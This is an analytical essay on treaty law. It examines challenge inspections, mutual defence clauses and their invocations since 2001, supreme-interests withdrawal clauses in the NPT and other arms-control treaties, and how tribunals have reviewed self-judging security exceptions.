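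A more optimistic explanation is that the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations so well that nobody needs to carry one out. A government considering a secret nerve agent plant has to reckon with the chance that a defector could bring inspectors to the site within days, and it may decide not to build. Nobody outside the government would see that decision, so the absence of inspections is consistent with both perfect deterrence and a procedure that everyone has forgotten.

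Governments have suspected breaches, though. In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran, a party to the convention, of keeping chemical weapons, but did not request an inspection. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining, and its opponents never requested a challenge inspection, even when they were sure it was cheating. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to his chemical weapons programme, far more than he had declared. The possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, but it may have deterred more cautious governments, especially those without a permanent member of the Security Council to protect them.

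Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. If deterrence works, the files of states that considered a secret programme should show that officials worried about inspection and chose smaller sites, or no programme, because of it. If the right to request inspections has simply fallen out of use, officials would hardly have mentioned it in those files, or would have noted that nobody ever uses it. Researchers could also look for private threats. If a state opened a site after a rival warned that it was about to request an inspection, that would be good evidence of deterrence, even though the official count of inspections stayed at zero. Syria's records are the most promising place to start, if the investigators now working there can find them and the new government lets them publish what they learn.

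Deterrence also depends on states believing that another state might request an inspection. By 2002, when the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, held a workshop on challenge inspections, specialists already worried that the procedure would lose credibility if nobody used it. Their worry was reasonable, but a first request that was refused or that led to a report of no violation could do more harm than another decade without a request. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for a nearly perfect case, or for another government to go first.

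## What did allies have to do once a mutual defence clause was invoked?

Allies invoked three mutual defence treaties within ten days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas no state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. Mutual defence clauses define their trigger, an armed attack on a member, fairly clearly but specify very little about the help the other members owe.

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO in 1949, treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each of the others must then take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Article 42(7) of the EU Treaty, in force since 2009, requires member states to give aid "by all the means in their power" when another member is "the victim of armed aggression on its territory".

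The EU wording sounds stronger because it doesn't leave each government to decide what is necessary. ECFR's *Article 42.7* traces it to the Brussels Treaty, an older Western European defence pact that promised "military and other aid". The EU's drafters left out the word "military" and added that the clause does not affect the special defence policies of certain members, a provision that covers neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua notes that a neutral state can send money or humanitarian aid, or help protect energy infrastructure.

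Article 5 of the NATO treaty obliges allies to help a member under attack without specifying how or how much. This wording was a compromise. The European founders wanted the United States to send forces automatically if one of them was attacked, according to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, but the Americans refused to promise that. Article 11 also lets each country follow its own constitution, which may mean asking parliament before sending troops abroad.

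The North Atlantic Treaty prescribes no procedure for deciding that an attack has occurred. According to NATO, an ally must have suffered an armed attack, which the others assess in good faith, and must request or agree to collective action. In practice, the members decide by consensus in the North Atlantic Council. But the duty falls on each ally individually, so a government could still conclude that it had to help even if the Council could not agree.

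The geographical limits are much firmer. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain could not invoke Article 5, because the treaty covers the North Atlantic area only north of the Tropic of Cancer.

### From 12 September to the Mediterranean patrols

The Council met on the evening of 12 September 2001, less than 24 hours after the attacks and before anyone had established who was responsible. It agreed that Article 5 would apply "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". The condition was needed because NATO does not count purely domestic terrorism as a trigger. The provisional decision let the allies show support immediately while they waited for the evidence.

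According to the encyclopedia article *2001 NATO Article 5 contingency*, the idea of invoking Article 5 came from NATO rather than the United States, which only had to consent. Germany, Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands were hesitant.

American officials briefed the Council on their investigation on 2 October, and the members confirmed that Article 5 applied. The treaty sets no standard of proof, and the allies relied on a classified briefing from the government that had been attacked. That seems reasonable in the case of al-Qaeda, but it would be uncomfortable if the evidence were weaker or the accused were a state with close ties to some members.

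Two days later, the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested, which NATO (2001) set out in a statement:

1. Share more intelligence on terrorism.
2. Help countries that faced greater terrorist threats because they supported the campaign.
3. Tighten security at American and other allied facilities on their territory.
4. Replace forces in NATO's area that the campaign needed elsewhere.
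5. Give blanket permission for military flights related to the campaign.
6. Open ports and airfields, including for refuelling.
7. Stand ready to send naval forces to the eastern Mediterranean.
8. Stand ready to send NATO's airborne radar aircraft.

None of these required an ally to send soldiers into combat. Several mainly required governments to give permission or coordinate better, which they could do quickly.

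The radar aircraft began patrolling American skies on 9 October. Five were deployed at first, according to Lindley-French's *NATO Redux*, while NATO counts seven in the whole operation. By mid-May 2002, 830 crew members from 13 countries had flown more than 360 sorties. The naval operation started on 26 October, with ships patrolling the Mediterranean to detect and deter terrorist activity. It continued until 2016, long after the emergency that had triggered it. Article 5 requires such measures to stop only once the UN Security Council has done what is needed to restore peace.

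The war in Afghanistan began on 7 October under American command, and British forces took part. The United States doubted NATO's capabilities and did not seek further support under Article 5. Many allies later sent troops anyway, but each decided to do so separately.

### Australia and the Americas

The 1951 ANZUS treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States commits each party to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitutional processes. The treaty covers attacks in the Pacific area, but it defines these to include attacks on a party's metropolitan territory, so the attacks on New York and Washington counted.

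Australia invoked the ANZUS treaty for the first time on 14 September 2001, in response to the 11 September attacks on the United States. Usually the victim asks for help, but here Australia declared that it owed help. It sent special forces, aircraft and ships, and announced a commitment of about 1,550 personnel. New Zealand also sent special forces, even though the United States had suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in the 1980s over a dispute about nuclear-armed ships.

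The Rio Treaty of 1947 covers the Americas and gives its deciding body more power than NATO's has. A two-thirds majority of the parties can impose binding measures, such as cutting diplomatic or economic relations, but no state has to use armed force without its consent. On 21 September 2001 the parties' foreign ministers declared that the attacks on the United States were attacks on all American states. They asked governments to use every legal means to find, extradite and punish anyone responsible who was on their territory. The mutual defence article refers to an attack "by any State", but the ministers applied it to the attacks by al-Qaeda.

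The Rio Treaty already had a poor record by the time of the September 2001 attacks. During the Falklands war, most of its members backed Argentina and asked each government to give the support it judged appropriate. The United States abstained from the vote and helped Britain. Mexico's president called the treaty obsolete days before the 2001 attacks, and Mexico gave notice of withdrawal a year later.

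### France asks its neighbours

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers from Islamic State, the jihadist group that then controlled parts of Syria and Iraq, killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande called the attacks acts of war and announced on 16 November that France would invoke Article 42(7). His defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, asked the other EU defence ministers for assistance the next day.

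France did not invoke the EU's solidarity clause, Article 222 of a companion treaty, although it was the more obvious choice because it expressly covers terrorist attacks. Parkes (2015) recalls speculation in the first hours that France would use it. The clause provides for help on the affected state's own territory, and under rules from 2014 a state can invoke it only if the crisis clearly overwhelms its own resources. France was coping at home and wanted help with its operations abroad. One explanation in the European Parliament's *The EU's mutual assistance clause* is that France also preferred to deal directly with other governments rather than through the EU institutions.

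France could also have turned to NATO. The Bulgarian article *Не е само член 5 на НАТО* cites the European Council on Foreign Relations' view that France wanted European support without involving the whole alliance. Hollande was also about to ask Russia to cooperate against Islamic State, which would have been harder to arrange through NATO.

The ministers unanimously promised their support and noted that the law required no formal decision from them. Nobody had to establish that the attacks were "armed aggression", or that someone abroad had directed them. Some academics thought this too casual. *Activation of Article 42(7) TEU* (Anghel and Cirlig, 2016) quotes Alexander Mattelaer, who told the European Parliament that if the clause was really about going to war, the EU's heads of government should have debated it.

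France then negotiated with each government separately. It asked for support in Syria and Iraq, and for help elsewhere, mainly in Africa, so that it could redeploy its own troops. By April 2016, thirteen countries had decided on a first contribution:

- Britain joined the air strikes in Syria and offered French aircraft the use of its base at Akrotiri in Cyprus.
- Germany's parliament approved up to 1,200 soldiers, with reconnaissance jets, a tanker aircraft and a frigate, for the campaign against Islamic State.
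- Belgium sent a frigate to escort the French aircraft carrier and raised its contingent in the EU's training mission in Mali from 90 to 175 for four months.
- Lithuania decided to send up to 40 soldiers to the UN mission in Mali.

Others gave little or nothing under the clause. Bulgaria had received no specific request. Denmark had an opt-out from EU defence policy, but was already part of the American-led coalition against Islamic State and planned to join the strikes in Syria after a request from the United States. Anghel and Cirlig report that some experts considered the overall result "rather disappointing".

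### Did the vague duty help?

| Clause | Time from attack to invocation | Who decided that it applied | What the text requires of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2001 | 1 day, provisionally; 21 days in full | All 19 members | Action that each deems necessary |
| ANZUS, 2001 | 3 days | Australia, the state offering help | Action to meet the common danger |
| Rio Treaty, 2001 | 10 days | The parties' foreign ministers | Assistance; the parties can vote for binding measures short of force |
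| EU, 2015 | 4 days | France, the state asking for help | Aid by all means in their power |

All four decisions came quickly by the standards of international law, and the open-ended duty probably helped, because a more demanding duty gives governments more reason to dispute whether it has been triggered. The hesitant governments of 2001 could accept that Article 5 applied because doing so did not commit them to any particular act. If the treaty had required each ally to send a brigade, some would have had a strong reason to argue that a terrorist attack with hijacked airliners was not an "armed attack".

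A member can choose what help to give, but it can't answer a valid request by saying that it owes nothing. Cypriot officials insisted in 2026 that aid under the EU clause was "a legal obligation, not a political choice", according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides demands that EU resume talks on mutual defence clause* (2026). But neither clause sets a minimum, so a government that wants to do very little can usually meet the obligation with a small contribution.

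The two main cases support this objection to different degrees. In 2001 the allies agreed to everything the United States requested, so their response was modest mainly because the United States wanted little from NATO. In 2015 France got less than it wanted, even though the EU clause was worded more strongly than NATO's. This suggests that a phrase like "all the means in their power" does not by itself produce much help.

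Even the help that France did receive may owe little to the clause. David Cameron, the British prime minister, already wanted to extend air strikes to Syria before the Paris attacks, and Denmark planned to join the same campaign although it had no duty under Article 42(7). Shock and sympathy might have led governments to offer similar help without a treaty.

Neither case shows what allies would do for a small country facing invasion. The United States and France had nuclear weapons and could fight without much assistance. For Estonia or Cyprus, a late or token response could be disastrous, so each ally's freedom to choose its response, which made agreement easy in 2001, would be a serious weakness.

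NATO addresses this problem mainly through arrangements outside Article 5. Its members have a joint command, hold exercises and keep multinational forces in eight countries on the eastern flank, from Estonia to Bulgaria. In 2023 they approved new regional defence plans, which set out in much more detail which forces would defend which places. An ally could still refuse to do its part, but it would have to abandon an agreed plan, and some of its soldiers might already be in the country under attack. The EU clause has no comparable structure behind it.

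### Planning in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, on his way to NATO's summit, President Donald Trump said his commitment to Article 5 depended on its definition, which made the clause's vague wording a more pressing concern. The allies reaffirmed the clause at the summit without changing its text, and agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. In September, around twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and Poland requested consultations under Article 4, which any ally can do when it feels threatened. NATO then strengthened its air defences in the east without invoking Article 5.

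Doubts about the United States also revived interest in the EU's mutual defence clause, Article 42(7). The Martens Centre's *What if the EU's mutual defence clause is triggered?* (2026) quotes Klaus Welle, a former head of the European Parliament's administration, as saying that the dispute over Greenland had changed thinking about American reliability. In March 2026 a drone hit the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. European states sent quick but improvised help, according to Le Taurillon's *Face aux attaques hybrides l'UE veut son propre « article 4 »*, and nobody invoked Article 42(7). The base is British sovereign territory, so it is not clear that Cyprus could have invoked it.

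Cyprus, which is outside NATO, then pressed for a plan. EU leaders meeting there in April asked officials for a "blueprint", as AFP's *EU preps 'blueprint' for mutual aid clause amid Trump worries* (2026) reported. In a paper, the EU's diplomatic service began by admitting that member states had no common understanding of how to invoke or apply the clause, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. It proposed that the EU could, if asked, help identify the attacker, collect the victim's requests and coordinate offers of aid.

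Ambassadors rehearsed the EU's mutual defence clause, Article 42(7), in Brussels on 4 May. The scenarios covered an attack on a NATO member, an attack on an EU state outside NATO, and a hybrid attack, such as sabotage or a cyberattack, below the threshold of NATO's Article 5. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, told reporters afterwards that the clause was very broad and vague and that governments still had to settle who does what, according to European Pravda. The work then stalled, and in October the Cypriot president wrote to the European Commission to ask for a timetable. In a later exercise, described in Philenews' *Η ΕΕ δοκίμασε το 42.7 μετά από φινλανδικό αίτημα για επίθεση*, Finland played a country that had already received aid under the solidarity clause and then invoked Article 42(7) after an armed attack.

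Batchik and Johnson (2026), in *Can the EU's mutual-defense clause replace NATO's Article 5?*, think the clause probably can't replace Article 5. They recommend modelling the clause's use on the EU's military, financial and humanitarian aid to Ukraine. This is realistic because the EU has years of practice at giving such aid and has no army of its own.

In September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a separate trigger for lesser attacks, the Emergency Security Protocol, after Germany accused Russia of planting an explosive drone beside a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport. Any member state could call the others to urgent consultations. The protocol would be easy to trigger because it would commit the others only to meet. The EU already has several instruments for such attacks, and EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response*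 (2026) concludes that the protocol's value would depend on linking the consultations to advance planning and graduated responses.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, supports the EU protocol but has warned against parallel military commands that could slow decisions during an attack, according to UNN's *The European Union is preparing its own immediate response mechanism*. He is less keen on making Article 5 more precise. In December he said Russia knew the red lines but the alliance deliberately left some ambiguity, as Kommersant's *Каллас сообщила о подготовке ЕС протокола для атак ниже порога статьи 5* reported. If the threshold were published, an attacker would know how far it could go without setting off a collective response.

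## When may a state leave a treaty by citing extraordinary events?

A mutual defence clause imposes duties on allies after an attack. Under a supreme-interests clause, a state cites an event in order to end its own duties. The best-known example is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two of the treaty's negotiators, reproduce the wording of Article X. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. It does so in four steps:

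1. The state decides for itself that such events have occurred.
2. It notifies all the other parties and the UN Security Council.
3. It includes a statement of the events it has in mind.
4. It waits three months, during which the treaty still binds it.

Nobody has to approve the withdrawal. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, so a government could not honestly cite a dispute over fishing rights, but the NPT doesn't assign anyone to check. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties* that a state can leave most treaties by sending a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons. Arms-control treaties are the main ones that require reasons, but they generally let the state judge whether its reasons meet the treaty's test.

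The phrase "extraordinary events" comes from the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. A 1962 American and British draft had named the events that would justify leaving, such as a nuclear explosion by a country outside the treaty. Soviet negotiators thought any sovereign state could leave anyway, so they saw no need for a clause. The two sides settled on vaguer words. The Americans were thinking mainly of China, but no party left when China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

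### The main withdrawals

| Notice | State and treaty | Waiting period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea, NPT | Three months; North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it took effect | American and South Korean military exercises; the IAEA's demand for a special inspection |
| 13 December 2001 | United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months, to 13 June 2002 | Other states and terrorists were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some states were developing long-range missiles |
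| 10 January 2003 | North Korea, NPT | One day, by its own count | American threats and pressure from the IAEA |
| 2 February 2019 | United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months, to 2 August 2019 | Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned |
| 9 June 2023 | Russia, Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 150 days, to 7 November 2023 | NATO's enlargement |

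The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could expect to survive a nuclear war it had started. President George W. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and in December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave. The events he cited concerned third countries and terrorists, and he did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Missiles had spread gradually, so a sceptic could question whether their spread was an extraordinary event. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did not contest the American right to leave. The United States began work on interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end, and Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons.

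The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had publicly accused Russia of violating it since 2014, which Russia denied. The American withdrawal notice gave Russia six months to destroy the disputed missiles, but Russia did not. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres.

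In 2007 Russia suspended its part in the conventional forces treaty, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Its formal exit sixteen years later therefore changed little in practice. The NATO members that belonged to the treaty responded to the exit by suspending the treaty too. The treaty's exit article includes the usual supreme-interests test but, unlike the NPT's, also names an event that would justify leaving: another party building up weapons outside the treaty's limits until they obviously threaten the balance of forces. Russia relied on the supreme-interests test.

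### Has North Korea left the NPT?

In March 1993, after the IAEA requested a special inspection at Yongbyon, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the treaty's ratification papers, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. They had no power to reject the notice, but the three-month notice period gave American diplomats time to negotiate. On 11 June North Korea agreed to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

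North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, as the 1994 deal that had frozen its plutonium programme collapsed. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea argued that it did not need to give notice again because its 1993 notice had already covered nearly all of the required three months.

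This argument requires that a state be able to pause its notice period and resume it later, but Article X does not mention suspension. Helfer explains that the general law of treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect. If North Korea did that in 1993, it had to give a new notice and wait the full three months. North Korea's reading would also defeat the purpose of the waiting period, because any state could serve all but the last day of its notice in a quiet year and then be free to leave overnight at any later time. The statement of events would also be out of date, since North Korea's complaints in 2003 differed from those it made in 1993.

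According to Helfer, a withdrawal that ignores a treaty's conditions has no effect, and the state remains a party and may be in breach. One could still treat North Korea's announcement of January 2003 as a fresh notice, in which case it left on 10 April 2003. The IAEA's board found North Korea in "further non-compliance" that February, but this did not settle the matter because North Korea was then still a party on either reading. The other members have never formally decided whether North Korea left. At their meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to choose whether to display it. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal, and Finke notes that the UN does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. These responses have had little effect on North Korea's weapons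 programme.

### Iran's threat to leave

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT for years, and more often since the bombing of the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes, with China, Niger and Russia against. A lawmaker, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, then submitted a withdrawal bill under the parliament's most urgent procedure. He argued that after the attacks on Iran, membership brought only harm. Mehr News' *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board* reports that the bill needed the speaker's approval before it could be debated. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran was still committed to not building nuclear weapons but that withdrawal remained a possible response to threats, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit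 Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*.

Iran had still not given notice by mid-November, when a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a serious national demand (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). The head of the parliament's national security committee has said that withdrawal bills are drafted and registered, and that members will pass one quickly once the country's leadership decides to leave (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

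If Iran leaves, the events it cites to justify withdrawal will be hard to dismiss. Two foreign powers have bombed nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to show that no material goes into weapons. The attacks were certainly extraordinary and closely related to the treaty's subject. Western governments would reply that Iran's own breaches led to the crisis, but Article X does not exclude events that the departing state helped cause.

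For now, Iran probably gains more from threatening to leave than it would from leaving. Once it left, it could no longer make the threat, and its exit could give Israel and the United States a reason to attack again. Helfer describes states using withdrawal as leverage in other organizations too. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrew its funding to pressure them, and later rejoined. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal also brought it direct talks with the United States.

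### The landmine ban

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has no supreme-interests test. A state can leave for any reason, but it must give "a full explanation of the reasons". Withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then at war, once the conflict ends.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five border Russia, and they cited the greater military threat since its invasion of Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. The treaty's lack of a supreme-interests test seems to have made no difference, because these governments could easily have met one. They would have judged for themselves whether the threat was grave enough.

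The rule about war did affect Ukraine, which was already fighting and so could not leave before the end of the conflict. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several parties objected. Its drafters had wanted to keep the ban in place during wars, when armies are most tempted to lay mines. But a state that believes its survival is at stake may stop complying even if the treaty does not let it leave.

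### How long should a state have to wait?

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied exit clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that about 60% had one. Almost all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Other scholars cite the study's data on notice periods for 86 agreements, presumably those with an exit clause. Finke puts a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of this group, so the NPT's three months is relatively short. The most common notice periods in treaties generally are twelve months and six months.

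Koremenos and Nau argue that notice periods protect the states that stay in a treaty. They found longer periods in agreements where members had more reason to cheat or take advantage of the others. The departing state remains bound during the notice period, so it cannot lawfully break the rules as soon as it announces its exit. After it leaves, it is still responsible for earlier breaches. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) argues more broadly that such details stop states from using flexible clauses opportunistically.

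The NPT fits this pattern badly, because the temptation to build a bomb in secret is strong but the notice period is only three months. One reason may be that a long wait would also hurt the state the clause is meant to protect. A government that leaves because a neighbour has acquired nuclear weapons doesn't want to wait two years before it can respond. Short notice was also less of a problem in 1968, when most members would have needed years to make a weapon. A state that already has a stock of highly enriched uranium could make one much sooner.

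### Does the clause weaken the treaty?

Defenders of supreme-interests clauses say that cautious governments would not join a treaty without them. A state that gives up a weapon forever risks an enemy getting one later, and the right to leave limits what the state can lose. The NPT has about 190 parties, and in more than half a century only North Korea has announced that it was leaving.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, although few agreements had them. This suggests that governments value protection against other members' sudden exits as well as their own freedom to leave. However, states were also more likely to sign if they had accepted similar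 exit clauses before, so some of the preference may be habit. The finding also may not apply to treaties on nuclear weapons, because giving up such weapons is a much larger commitment than joining a fisheries agreement.

Critics answer that a commitment does little good if a state can drop it as soon as it becomes burdensome. The states most likely to use the clause are the ones whose restraint matters most, and all three of the other treaties in the table collapsed or lost their main purpose after one large power left. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the critics' best example, because it was still limiting what both sides built when it ended. The other two are weaker evidence, because Russia had stopped carrying out the conventional forces treaty long before it left and, if the American accusation was right, was already violating the INF Treaty.

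North Korea's record with another treaty suggests what would happen without an exit clause. In 1997 it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw, and the Secretary-General thought every other party would have to consent. North Korea seems to have accepted this, Helfer notes, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report. The missing clause therefore kept it in the treaty and reporting, but hardly anyone would claim it has respected its citizens' civil and political rights since.

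On balance, the clause's defenders have the better case. A government determined to arm can break a treaty in secret or stop obeying it, and formal withdrawal at least warns the other parties. But the clause also makes leaving more respectable, which probably mattered more to the United States in 2001 than to North Korea in 2003.

### Making it harder to leave with the benefits

A member of the NPT can acquire reactors, enrichment plants and trained engineers with foreign help, which it gets because it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. It can then leave the treaty and keep them. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty, so inspectors lose their right of entry on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

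The most common proposal is to keep safeguards permanently on everything a state acquired while it was a party. Precedents include some older IAEA agreements, which cover particular plants and do not depend on NPT membership. Helfer also points out that many investment treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after a state ends them. Suppliers can set conditions too. In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Security Council encouraged exporters to require a right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. A state could in principle ship back enriched uranium, but it could not return the knowledge it had gained, and nobody has explained how a supplier would repossess a working reactor from an unwilling government.

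Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wants the UN Security Council to decide in advance what happens when a state leaves after the agency has found it in breach. Under his plan, a standing resolution would treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace and require continued inspections. This would avoid a vote in the middle of a crisis, when a permanent member might use its veto to protect a friendly state. The Council has not passed such a resolution. In 2009 it promised only to address any notice of withdrawal without delay.

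Many non-aligned governments oppose such changes, which they see as rewriting a sovereign right they relied on when they joined. Their objection has less practical force for the NPT, which almost every state has already joined, than it would for a new treaty. A cautious government might refuse to sign a new treaty if leaving meant accepting inspectors for another twenty years.

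## Who has the last word on whether a condition has been met?

A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty decides for itself whether its reasons justify leaving, and no court has examined those reasons. Courts and trade panels have examined similar claims under other treaties, and the result has often depended on two or three words in the treaty's text.

The wording of a security exception determines how far a court can review a state's use of it. If the exception allows measures "necessary" to protect the state's essential security interests, the clause is reviewable, and a court can decide for itself whether the measures were necessary. If it allows measures that the state "considers necessary" for that purpose, the clause is self-judging, and a court can ask at most whether the state honestly thought so. "Deems" works in the same way as "considers", as in NATO's promise that each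 ally will take the action it "deems necessary".

One clause can leave some questions to the state and others to a tribunal. Suppose a treaty lets a state close its border "during an epidemic" for as long as it considers necessary. The state decides when to reopen the border, but a tribunal could still find that there was no epidemic.

A condition worded so that others can review it also needs a body with the authority to review it. The test for reporting a reactor accident is worded this way, but many parties have opted out of courts and arbitration, so in practice they decide for themselves whether the test has been met.

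### One embargo before two tribunals

On 1 May 1985, President Ronald Reagan banned trade with Nicaragua, whose left-wing government he called a threat to American security. Nicaragua challenged the embargo in two forums.

At the International Court of Justice it relied on a 1956 friendship treaty with the United States, which had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court reasoned as follows in its 1986 judgment:

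1. The treaty gave the Court power to settle disputes about its meaning, and that included the exception.
2. The exception said "necessary". The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty, instead said "which it considers necessary". Under the 1956 treaty, then, necessity was not for the United States alone to judge.
3. It was not enough for a measure to help protect American security. It had to be necessary for that purpose.
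4. The Court had no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies threatened essential American interests. In a passage that SUNS (1986), a trade news bulletin, quoted, it was therefore "unable to find that the embargo was necessary".

The United States had stopped taking part in the case by then and offered no evidence of a threat. The judgment shows how the Court reads the word "necessary", but the judges never had to weigh a fully argued security claim.

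Nicaragua also complained under the GATT. At that time a panel needed the agreement of every member, including the accused. According to the GATT panel's report, the United States agreed on condition that the panel could not judge the "validity of or motivation for" its security claim. The panel therefore made no finding on whether the embargo was justified, but it pointed out that if each country alone interpreted the exception, the others could hardly stop anyone from overusing it.

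The wording of the two clauses explains only part of the difference, because the United States had also limited what the GATT panel could examine. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT in 1995, can no longer do that. A panel now goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to stop it.

### A refusal without reasons

Bernard Borrel, a French judge advising Djibouti's government, was found dead there in 1995. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its file on the case. A 1986 convention between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it considered that complying would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Another article required it to give reasons for any refusal. France refused in June 2005.

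The International Court of Justice accepted in 2008 that this wording gave France very wide discretion. But France still had to use that discretion in good faith, a duty that applies under every treaty. The Court took this to mean that France could refuse only for reasons the convention allowed, and that the official who refused had to have the authority to do so.

France told the Court that the file contained declassified defence secrets, along with witness statements from another open case. According to IHRDA, an African human rights institute that publishes case law, the Court found that these reasons fell within the exception. The Court also declined to order France to send the file with some pages removed. It did not decide for itself whether releasing the file would harm France.

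The ICJ's judgment in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* went against France on a smaller point, finding that its letter of 6 June 2005 broke the convention by giving no reasons. The International Law Observer, a legal blog, quotes the Court's view that a brief explanation lets a state "substantiate its good faith". An explanation may also show the other side how to change its request. The Court considered its finding of a breach a sufficient remedy, so France kept the file.

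*Declaration of Judge Keith* describes good faith in broader terms. It quotes an earlier ruling that parties must apply a treaty "in a reasonable way" that allows it to achieve its purpose. On that view, a state that refused nearly every request could be in breach even if each refusal, taken alone, had an acceptable reason.

### Russia's transit bans

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or the arms trade, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

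No panel ruled on what this meant for more than seventy years. The first to do so, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, heard a complaint Ukraine brought in 2016. Russia had made road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and had banned some goods from crossing its territory. Russia hardly defended the restrictions on their merits. It argued that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked the exception. The United States, which took part as a third party, also thought the panel could make no findings, and called the matter "non-justiciable".

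The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), identifies three things that "which it considers" might cover:

- whether the action is necessary;
- what the state's essential security interests are;
- whether one of the three listed circumstances exists.

The panel rejected Russia's claim that a state can decide for itself whether a listed circumstance exists. The list is meant to limit a state's discretion, and it could not do so if the state also made that decision. If Russia were right, a member would be bound by its trade obligations only for as long as it wanted to be. Outsiders can also establish as a matter of fact whether there is a war or an emergency.

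The panel found support in the negotiations of 1947. The American delegate had warned against an exception so broad that countries could pass off commercial measures as security measures. When Australia asked whether members could still complain about security measures, he said they could. But his answer also helps the other side, because he thought a country could not call such a measure a violation but could seek redress "of some kind" for the harm. That sounds more like compensation than a review of the security claim.

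The panel's test comes down to five questions:

1. Was there a war or other emergency? The panel decides. An emergency can be an armed or latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not count unless they raise military or public-order concerns.
2. Did the state act during the emergency? The panel decides this too.
3. Which essential security interests did the state want to protect? The state chooses them in good faith, but it has to explain them, and in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict.
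4. Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? The panel rejects them only if the connection is implausible.
5. Were the measures necessary? The state decides.

Russia answered the first question evasively, describing a "hypothetical" country with unrest near a neighbour's border, refugees and sanctions. It said it did this because it could not disclose some information. It then pointed to a paragraph on the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine in one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel looked instead at public sources, which showed that the UN General Assembly had recognized by December 2016 that the situation involved armed conflict, and that several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel therefore found an emergency dating from 2014.

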